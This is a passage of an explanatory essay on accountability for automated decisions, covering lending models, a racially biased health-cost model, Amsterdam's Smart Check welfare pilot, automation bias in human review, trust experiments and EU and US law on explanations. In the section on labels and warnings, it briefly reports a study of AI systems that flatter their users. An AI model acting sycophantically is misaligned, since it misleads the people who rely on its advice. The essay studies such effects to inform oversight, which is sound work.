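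For the declined applicant, the equivalent would be a record of why the bank set its lending cutoff at 0.40. It might show that the bank expected to lose money on people below that score, based on loans it made during a recession. She or a regulator could then argue that the recession made the cutoff too strict. The record might also show that nobody had a reason for using the time of day, and that the developers had fed in every variable they had. This record is better than an explanation of her score for judging whether the rule is justified, but it won't help her find a mistake in her file or decide what to do before she applies again.

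The argument depends on complete and honest records, and the evidence on that isn't very encouraging. Dabek's team checked the 43 device plans for the three parts that the FDA recommends and for a plan to notify users. Only 72% reported all four. The impact assessment was most often missing, although it is probably the most useful part for judging whether a change is a good idea. The team used FDA databases, so some of the missing parts may exist in files that the FDA and the manufacturer can see but outsiders can't.

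The companies' public records also had gaps. OpenAI conceded that its release notes had said too little about its changes to GPT-4o, and xAI's prompt history lacked an instruction that turned out to matter. The companies' internal records may be better.

Accuracy is harder to measure than completeness. People who write down their reasons after a decision can easily make the process look more careful than it was, and OpenAI's account, however frank, dates from after the rollback. Han makes a related point with a simple formula for how well retained records explain a decision:

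$$E = \omega\,\phi$$

Here ω is the share of important steps that the records cover, and φ is how faithfully they reflect what happened, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Records that cover 90% of the steps with a faithfulness of 0.2 give an E of 0.18, and covering the last 10% would raise it only to 0.20. Han did not measure E in any of the four studies, so this is a way of thinking about records, not a finding about them. It does explain how a firm can produce more paperwork every year without becoming easier to audit.

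The bank can make its reasons more believable by writing them down before it sees the test results and sending a hash of the document to its regulator the same day. An auditor can also test some of the reasons. If the developers wrote that including the time of day improves accuracy, the auditor can retrain the model without it and see how much accuracy falls. But the auditor has no similar way to check a statement that the developers never considered whether this input might penalise shift workers.

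## Oversight of data and of human decisions

Even if a bank logs every change to its model and collects every approval its rules require, the model can still be predicting the wrong thing. Such faults start with the people who choose the data, the target (what the model should predict), the cutoff and the use of the score. PDPC recommends a data provenance record, which shows where data came from and what people have done to it since. That record covers only the choice of data, but the best-known case of a biased model in American health care came mainly from the choice of target.

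### A model that predicted cost instead of need

US health systems use risk models to pick patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, models like this score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used, with data on 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients of a large academic hospital. At least four human choices affected who got help:

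| Choice | What people chose | Record that would expose a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Insurance claims from the previous year, without race | A provenance record noting that claims cover only the care people received |
| Target | Total medical cost in the following year | The written definition of the target, with results for other measures of need |
| Threshold | Automatic selection from the 97th percentile, referral to a doctor from the 55th | The health of patients near each cutoff, by race |
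| Use | Doctors decide whether referred patients should join | Enrolments compared with the model's scores, by race |

A model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. Cost seemed a sensible target because sicker people usually cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They may have had more trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, and doctors may have treated them differently.

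The team found the bias by comparing scores with patients' later health. Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The team then simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

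The team did not need to understand how the model calculated a score to discover this, but it did need the inputs, the scores, the health records and the definition of the target. Developers often keep some of these secret. Repeatability tests would have missed the problem. PDPC's fairness test, which changes a person's race and checks whether the decision changes, would also have missed it because race was not an input. Even validation could have missed it if the developer had checked only costs, since Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same costs.

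Knowing the target also made the model easier to fix. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergencies and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was chronic illness. The developer of the original model repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. A new target that combined health and cost then reduced the bias by 84%, by the measure they used, without changing the type of model or its inputs.

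### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to replace the caseworker who first decides which welfare applications deserve investigation. The Netherlands had recently gone through a scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk profiles, and the city wanted to avoid such mistakes. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so the city also wanted fewer investigations and a larger share that found something wrong.

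Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. Their story, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025, republished by the Pulitzer Center), describes a careful process. The city used an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, the same interpretable kind of model as in the heart-attack study. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Its data protection officer, a city data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

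The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop several inputs, but in March 2022 it asked the city to stop scoring applicants altogether. It argued that scoring everybody was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The training data also had warning signs. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that its label, "investigation-worthy", was open to subjective interpretation. More than half the past cases in the training data had that label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model that learns from such data is likely to flag too many people.

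The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants depended on the definition of fairness:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
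| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants appear worse off in the first three rows, and Dutch applicants do in the last. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Making a model interpretable doesn't settle which measure to use, but recording the reason for the choice lets other people challenge it.

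The city then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to past applicants with non-Western nationalities who had needed investigation and more to those who had not. On the test data, this almost closed the gap. In 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications, and the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than the old process at picking the right applications to investigate. With so few applications, some of the reversal may have been chance, but the city could not show that the model was fair. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

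Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, thinks the process failed. In his view, Amsterdam used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still went ahead with a fundamentally bad idea. Others could reasonably argue that the process succeeded, because the city measured the failure, gave journalists the evidence and stopped before many people suffered. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, one of the pilot's data scientists, pointed out that stopping was also a choice. The city went back to caseworkers, who, in its own test, had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

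Each side is right about a different part of the process. The system was unfair despite its interpretable model, documentation and expert approvals, and the approvals gave no warning that it would fail. The trials exposed the failure because investigators checked the flags and the city compared the errors by group. A bank could run the same kind of trial on a black box. But no trial could have resolved the Participation Council's objection about whether the city should score welfare applicants at all.

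The researcher Hilde Weerts also points out, in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, that people can only really establish discrimination once it has happened. Amsterdam's first test shows how to limit the damage, since it found bias before any flag could affect an applicant.

Amsterdam's records were unusually open, but they had gaps. When the city reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not recreate its own split between training and test data. Some figures for the adjusted model also differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use without giving a reason. Yet it still describes the model as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics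 and better than staff at choosing cases.

An accurate analysis may also stay inside an organisation. The board of the Dutch benefits agency UWV had an analysis from December 2025 that found the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. Dutch media revealed the analysis the following October, and the minister then called for a thorough investigation, as Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*.

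### What a reviewer can do without a reason

Smart Check was meant to be used with human review. The Algorithm Register describes three employees who would each handle a flagged application in turn, with training and instructions meant to keep them from trusting the model too much. Many organisations offer similar assurances, so it matters what a reviewer can do with an output that comes without a reason.

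Suppose a loan officer sees only the score of 0.37 and the application. She can compare the inputs with the applicant's payslips and notice that someone has entered monthly income as annual income. She can look for facts the model never received, such as a new job. She can also judge the application herself before looking at the score. But if she would approve the loan and the model would not, she can't tell whether the model made a mistake or found a pattern she missed. A faithful explanation would help because she could check the inputs that counted most.

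Neither she nor an explanation of one score is likely to reveal a bias like the one in the health-risk model. Doctors in that hospital received extra information about the patients the model referred and could consider each one for the programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

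A doctor who sees one patient at a time can't easily notice that Black patients tend to be sicker than other patients with the same score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles: people "in the loop" approve each decision, people "on the loop" step in when something looks wrong, and people "over the loop" set goals and review overall results. The bank's loan officers are in the loop. The bank also needs someone over the loop to compare results across groups, and that person doesn't need an explanation of any single score.

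### How to measure whether review is real

Organisations often cite the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. It is easy to calculate from the bank's log and reveals surprisingly little. Imagine two teams that each review 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Right outputs overturned | 20 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
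| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Errors left after review | 40 | 180 |

Team B might as well be overriding at random, and the bank would make fewer mistakes without it. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and f the share of right outputs that they overturn, review reduces errors only when

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,f$$

When 10% of a model's outputs are wrong, reviewers who catch half the errors still introduce more errors than they fix if they overturn more than about 5.6% of the correct outputs. This limit is lower for more accurate models.

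Real override rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, reports that judges in one experiment followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Another study found that some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations, but an average for a whole court doesn't show which ones. Rates can also change over time. In a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool and then drifted back towards their old habits. A bank that measures its reviewers only once, just after launch, may therefore get a misleading result.

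Seeded test cases measure c and f directly. The bank could take 20 old applications, enter monthly income as annual income in each, and mix them and some unaltered controls into the officers' real work. It would have to keep the test results from reaching real customers. If officers caught 15 of the 20 errors, their true catch rate could still be between about 51% and 91%, so the bank would need to repeat the test or use many more cases.

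Telling reviewers that errors are rare can make them check much less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) examined reviews of AI-drafted briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. All 40 reviews included at least one check against the source material when the instructions gave the true rate, but 29 of 40 included none when the instructions put it at 3%. Reviewers corrected the error whenever they looked up a line that exposed it, and all 16 missed errors were in reviews where they hadn't looked one up. The experiment did not examine how people search for rare faults, so a bank shouldn't expect the same numbers from its loan officers, but it could easily log whether they open applicants' payslips.

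Seeding works best for mistakes with a known right answer. The bank can plant a wrong income figure, but it seldom knows who would have repaid, so it can't plant an applicant whom the model misjudged. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues more generally that nobody can judge whether a reviewer's decision was biased without knowing the correct outcome. In hiring, a developer and an employer may disagree about which outcome is fair. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, in which case the test would overstate how well reviewers catch errors.

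### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output and disregard evidence against it. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. All of them could see the mammogram, so access to independent information was not enough to prevent the bias.

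Effects were much smaller in other experiments. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, people gave an answer before they saw the AI's. Wrong feedback then reduced their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the West Point military academy with the general public, participants also answered before they received advice. The rate of switching to a wrong AI answer was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Committing to an answer first may protect people, but the tasks differ too much to be sure that it explains the smaller effects.

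Motivation and effort probably matter as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result.

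Experts also accept wrong advice, as the mammogram experiment shows. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found clinicians who accepted wrong advice but also some who dismissed alerts or trusted the system too little. A bank can't assume that its officers resemble any of these groups, so it has good reason to test them.

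### Green's critique and the conditions for useful review

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. Worse, the promise of human review can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and shift blame from the agency or vendor to the reviewer. Green therefore wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their proposed form of review works. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan before the agency adopts it.

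Amsterdam did part of this. The city tested its model thoroughly and consulted the people the model would affect, but it overruled them, and it told elected city councillors about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. Its instructions against automation bias were sensible, but they don't show that reviewers will catch errors.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that many reviewers fail because they have too little time, no information beyond the model's output, or no real power to disagree. There is some evidence that people do better without these handicaps. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company where Kaya works. Its recruiters could look through or skip an AI's list of suggestions, search a database of over 180,000 CVs themselves, and decide whom to contact. The database hid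 candidates' names, photos and gender.

The study divided women's chance of being on a list by men's, so 1 would mean parity. The ratio was 0.70 for the AI's top suggestions, 0.79 for the candidates recruiters contacted from the AI's list, 0.81 when recruiters ignored the list and did their own search, and 0.85 overall when they checked the list and then searched. The candidates whom recruiters looked at more closely also tended to be more balanced by gender, which fits the idea that taking more time reduces the imbalance.

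This is encouraging, but recruiters chose when to use the AI, often based on how hard the job seemed, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may partly reflect differences between the jobs. The study also measured gender balance, not whether recruiters found the best candidates. The doctors who reviewed the health model's referrals had extra information and some authority, but they barely changed the racial pattern in those referrals. The three conditions seem to make useful review more likely without guaranteeing it.

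A bank could meet these conditions for borderline cases at a reasonable cost. An officer would judge each application scoring between 0.35 and 0.40 before seeing the score, with enough time to read the documents and the power to approve the loan. When she overturned a refusal, the bank would eventually find out whether the borrower repaid. To learn whether the refusals she agreed with were correct, the bank would also have to lend to a few of those applicants.

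## What experiments show about trust

PDPC claims in its proposal that users will have more confidence in a system if its results are repeatable. Researchers can test claims like this in two ways. They can ask people how much they trust a system, which measures the trust they feel. Or they can observe whether people accept the system's answers when it is right and reject them when it is wrong, which measures how well their trust matches its reliability.

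The two measures can produce opposite results. Suppose a bank sends every declined applicant a certificate showing that the model's decision is repeatable, and complaints fall by a third. If the applicants whom the model misjudged also stopped complaining, the certificate increased trust but did harm.

### Explanations

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system is and how much its users trust it. That correlation accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies were surveys of how much people felt they trusted a system, so the result doesn't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

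Explanations also do little to improve people's decisions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments in which 7,706 people classified cases with help from an AI, some with explanations and some without. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, so a random person who got them would outperform a random person who didn't about 52.5% of the time. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but 0.05 and not statistically significant in those with a low risk. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice.

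Counterfactual explanations had no measurable effect in Haag's analysis (−0.02), but the participants were classifying cases rather than deciding what to change before applying again. Some individual experiments had better results. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) asked 4,302 online workers to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance.

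Explanations can have a small average effect because they make people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults difficult yes-or-no style questions and answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

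| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column is the average of accuracy on right and wrong answers. People agreed more with wrong answers partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong.)

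Theta's explanations were arguments for its answers, not descriptions of how a model had reached them, so they differ from an explanation of how a model produced a credit score. Its sources resemble a record that people can check, and they were the only addition that made people less likely to accept wrong answers, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Several participants said that links made an answer more credible, which suggests that a record can also reassure people who never open it.

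Results for professionals are mixed too. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* reviews ten studies. Explanations raised trust in five studies and had no effect in two. In another two, they raised trust in some cases and lowered it in others, and one study was inconclusive. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews experiments that tested whether people relied on AI when they should. Design changes meant to improve reliance did so in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

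People may not notice whether an explanation is faithful. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compares classifiers with accuracy scores of 0.03, 0.76 and 0.97, each with more and less faithful explanations. Participants shifted towards a classifier's answers more when it was more accurate, regardless of the explanations. For the most accurate classifier, self-reported trust averaged 2.7 with both faithful and unfaithful explanations. This suggests that a bank with an accurate model could give applicants the wrong reasons without losing their trust.

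### Track records

If the bank published an accuracy figure, people might trust its model more than the figure justifies. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants tried to detect deception with a machine's help. Telling them how accurate the machine was made them trust it more, even when the stated accuracy was only 50%. Explaining the 50% figure as a frequency removed almost all of this effect. A repeatability score of 1.000 might increase trust in the same way, although the experiment didn't test that.

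Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) let people see an AI's track record for themselves in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In the third of four experiments, 420 students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then got an AI's advice on five of them. Depending on the student, the AI argued for the right answer on all of the first four or for the wrong answer on all four. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer the student was very sure of (95% confident on average). Only some students learned the correct answer after each round.

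Among students who had full conversations with the AI, these shares switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question:

| The AI's record | Students who learned the correct answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

Students who got feedback learned to distrust the bad adviser. Those without feedback followed it at least as often as the good one (the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance). In an earlier experiment without feedback, 128 students rated the always-wrong AI as mistaken more often than the always-right one, but they were just as likely to follow it on the last question.

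Trust can mislead people even when it is deserved. Relying on an adviser that has been right four times out of four is reasonable, but here it led 67% of students to give up a correct answer. A loan officer who has watched the bank's model do well for a year could drop a sound objection for the same reason.

Visible errors reduced trust, but only partly. In the first experiment, 123 students got feedback after every round. When the always-wrong AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 56% of the time in the first round and 35% in the fourth. On the final question, which they felt unsure about, they switched 61% of the time. So people may be least able to use what they have learned about a bad adviser when they know little about the subject, which is also when they most want advice.

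Track records affected trust in AI advisers more than trust in human ones. In the fourth experiment, where all participants got feedback, they sided with the AI in 90% of the final disagreements if its record was perfect and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the first round, participants sided with the AI in 83% of disagreements and with human advisers in 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start out trusting an AI and lose that trust when they see it fail.

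That is a problem for lending, where many of the model's mistakes go unseen because the bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Applicants and loan officers would probably behave more like the students who got no feedback, unless the bank lends to some people it would normally refuse and shows its officers the results.

### What people say they want

Members of the public say that explanation matters to them. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people. Representative samples in the US and the UK rated how important it was that people could understand an AI's decisions in various uses, averaging 3.70 and 3.68 out of 5 respectively. People cared more when the stakes were high, as in parole decisions, and when the AI was allocating something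 scarce.

When they had to choose between the two, however, people put accuracy ahead of interpretability, and they did so most when stakes were high and resources scarce. Lending often fits both descriptions. In a survey of 342 AI users in South Korea, *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* also finds that trust was more closely associated with how accurate people thought an AI was than with how well they felt they understood it. (The survey can't show which caused which.)

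People who had longer to think gave answers that varied more by setting. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each of 18 people who met for five days. The jurors preferred accuracy in two healthcare scenarios. In two scenarios outside healthcare, they valued explainability at least as much as accuracy, partly because explanations help people learn and improve their future prospects. The declined applicant wants an explanation for much the same reason.

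These attitudes concern hypothetical systems whose accuracy the researchers had specified. They suggest that many people would give up an explanation for better decisions, at least in medicine. None of the three studies offered people a system that was merely consistent, so they don't show that people would give up an explanation for consistency alone.

### Labels and warnings

An applicant is more likely to see a label than an audit report. For the 2023 study *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues conducted 12 interviews and a representative survey of 302 people. Labels significantly increased people's trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially in high-stakes scenarios. The survey measured how people felt about the scenarios and did not test whether labels helped them tell good systems from bad ones.

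Other results conflict with this. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) contrasts an experiment in which labels increased trust in AI with a study by Wischnewski and colleagues that did not find the same benefit. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), calling a car's AI "trustworthy" did not significantly change whether people thought such technology would abuse its advantage over them.

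One possible reason is a trust tipping point, which *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) also discusses. According to this theory, a label can raise trust in a system up to a certain level of trustworthiness but adds nothing beyond it. If so, a certificate might greatly increase trust in a mediocre lending model but would add little for an excellent one. A certifier would therefore have to be strict about which models get the label, because applicants' reactions would not separate the excellent models from the mediocre ones.

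Warnings have a related weakness. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people, some of whom saw a warning that the AI tended to flatter its users. The warning slightly reduced their stated trust in the AI, by 0.11 standard deviations for its performance and 0.18 for its morals, but had little effect on how far they followed its advice. A bank that surveyed its customers after adding a warning might wrongly conclude that they had become more careful.

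### Consistent and inconsistent answers

There is much less evidence on consistency itself. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* asserts that "inconsistent approvals or denials erode user trust", which is plausible, but very few experiments have shown people repeated answers and measured the effect on trust.

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) ran the experiment closest to this question, a small study reported in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*. Nineteen people at a university, nearly all of them graduate students, tried two formats. In one they saw a single answer from GPT-4, and in the other they saw ten answers to the same question and were told to imagine they had asked it on ten separate occasions. They filled in a trust questionnaire after each format. The scores did not differ significantly, though a study of 19 people would probably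 have detected only a large effect.

In the interviews, some participants took agreement between the model's answers as a sign of accuracy, and one said that the overlap made the model seem "pretty reliable". Another said that frequent disagreement would lower their trust, but also thought that varied answers showed how much the model knew.

One of the questions, a puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother, shows why agreement is a risky guide. The answer is Clarissa, who has a brother and is the youngest in her family. Eight of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce begin by naming Keira, who is the oldest in her family and so cannot have an elder brother.

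Contradictions within a single answer can be a useful warning. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the statement that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions at random, so the questions with contradictory explanations may also have been easier to get right.

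In another experiment with Theta, from *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), inconsistent explanations lowered people's average confidence in their own answers from 5.24 to 4.68 but didn't change the accuracy of those answers. Both experiments concern explanations that contradict themselves, rather than models that change their answers when rerun. Still, they suggest that if people use inconsistency to spot errors, making a system more consistent without making it more accurate could make its errors harder to see.

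There is also a theoretical reason to expect repeatability to build trust. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* describes a theory by Jacovi and colleagues in which people trust an AI when they are vulnerable to its decisions and can anticipate them. If a lending model is repeatable, an applicant who reapplies with the same details can expect the same refusal, but repeatability doesn't help her anticipate the result if her details change.

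Reproducibility is more useful to people who can act on it. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who build systems from several AI agents. One wanted developers to share their models, code and everything else needed to reproduce the results. Others wanted logs so they could find out which agent had caused a problem.

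The developers had a different idea of what ordinary users need. One expected users to respond first with "prove it", and thought companies would want to know that a system works before they worried about transparency. Transparency is essential for long-term trust, but few people ask for it early on, when it would be easiest to build in. These are the opinions of a few developers at one company, and Naik and colleagues did not measure anyone's trust. Still, the developers' guess about users fits the experiments on accuracy better than PDPC's does.

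### The experiment that is missing

There seems to be no published experiment that compares repeatability with explanation directly. It would not be hard to run. Researchers could show people loan decisions from one of three models:

| Model | Right decisions | Same answer when rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Good and stable | 90% | Always |
| Poor and stable | 60% | Always |
| Poor and unstable | 60% | 80% of the time |

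Each person would also get the model's repeatability score, a summary of its audit trail, a faithful explanation of the decision, the result of an independent accuracy test, or no further information. They would then let the decision stand or send it for review, and rate how much they trusted the model. The researchers would compare trust ratings and how often people accepted right and wrong decisions across the five groups.

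The repeatability score could help people avoid the unstable model, but both stable models would get the same score. If the score made people accept more decisions from both stable models, PDPC would be right that repeatability increases confidence, but some of that confidence would be misplaced. If acceptance didn't change, the proposal would fail to increase confidence as intended.

The experiment would need far more than 19 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 70% to 75%, researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group, if each person judged one decision. They could run a study of that size online with members of the public.

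Loan officers and auditors would need a separate version of the experiment, because there are fewer of them and they use information differently. Each could judge several dozen cases, and the auditors should be able to open the full log and rerun the model with altered inputs. They might then discover that the poor model ignores income, which an applicant could not learn from reading "100 out of 100 reruns agreed."

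## What law and supervisors require: records, reasons or both

A bank can't always send a declined applicant a repeatability score in place of an explanation. Singapore's framework is voluntary, but European and American laws give many people a right to reasons, and some also require organisations to keep records. The bank's obligations to the applicant therefore depend mostly on where she lives.

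### A refused phone contract in Vienna

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the court papers call CK, on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

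The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which recognises "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data, so that the person can challenge the result.

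Sending CK a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation would not suffice, because neither is short or clear enough. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. But the court suggested that telling CK how far different data about her would have changed the result could be enough. This is a counterfactual explanation, so the bank could probably comply by telling the declined applicant that 15% less debt would have got her the loan, provided it has kept the version of the model it used to assess her.

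PDPC's fallback would therefore fail in the EU for any decision that this right covers. A bank that called its model too complex to explain, and offered repeatable results instead, would probably be breaking the law. The right applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. But the bank can't easily avoid it by having an employee sign the letter. In December 2023 the same court ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. (The GDPR may change. The lawyer Jade Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that a proposal to amend it was still before the European Parliament in August 2026.)

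The ruling does less to help CK find out whether an explanation is true. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over the formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and a year of scores produced by the same formula. CK could have used these to check the result herself. The Court of Justice did not adopt that list. If the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, the company has to show it to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much CK can see.

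In her case, the mismatch between a good score and a refusal showed that something was wrong. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a low score with plausible but invented reasons, she would have had no way to tell that they were invented. A regulator with her data and the right version of the model could rerun the decision and test the stated reasons. So even where the law requires reasons, somebody may need records to check whether those reasons are true.

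### The Houston teachers who could not check their scores

In a case in Texas, people complained mainly that they could not check a score. From the 2011–12 school year, Houston's public school district judged teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved. A private company, SAS, calculated this with a secret system called EVAAS. It compared the average progress of a teacher's students with the state average, then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain it was:

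$$\text{Teacher Gain Index} = \frac{\text{EVAAS score}}{\text{standard error}}$$

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. A teacher with a score of −4 and a standard error of 1.99 would have an index of −2.01 and fall into that category. With a standard error of 2.01, the index would be −1.99 and the teacher would be one category higher. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between the two.

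The scores mattered for teachers' jobs. For two years, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it judged head teachers partly on whether they met that goal. In each of three school years, 20% to 25% of teachers rated ineffective left. Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014.

SAS would not show its program to the teachers or even the district, and the district never audited the scores. The district admitted that any teacher who tried to recalculate a score would fail. The teachers' expert also failed, despite having much more access to the code than a teacher would get. To correct a mistake in one teacher's score, the district would have had to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could have changed other teachers' scores.

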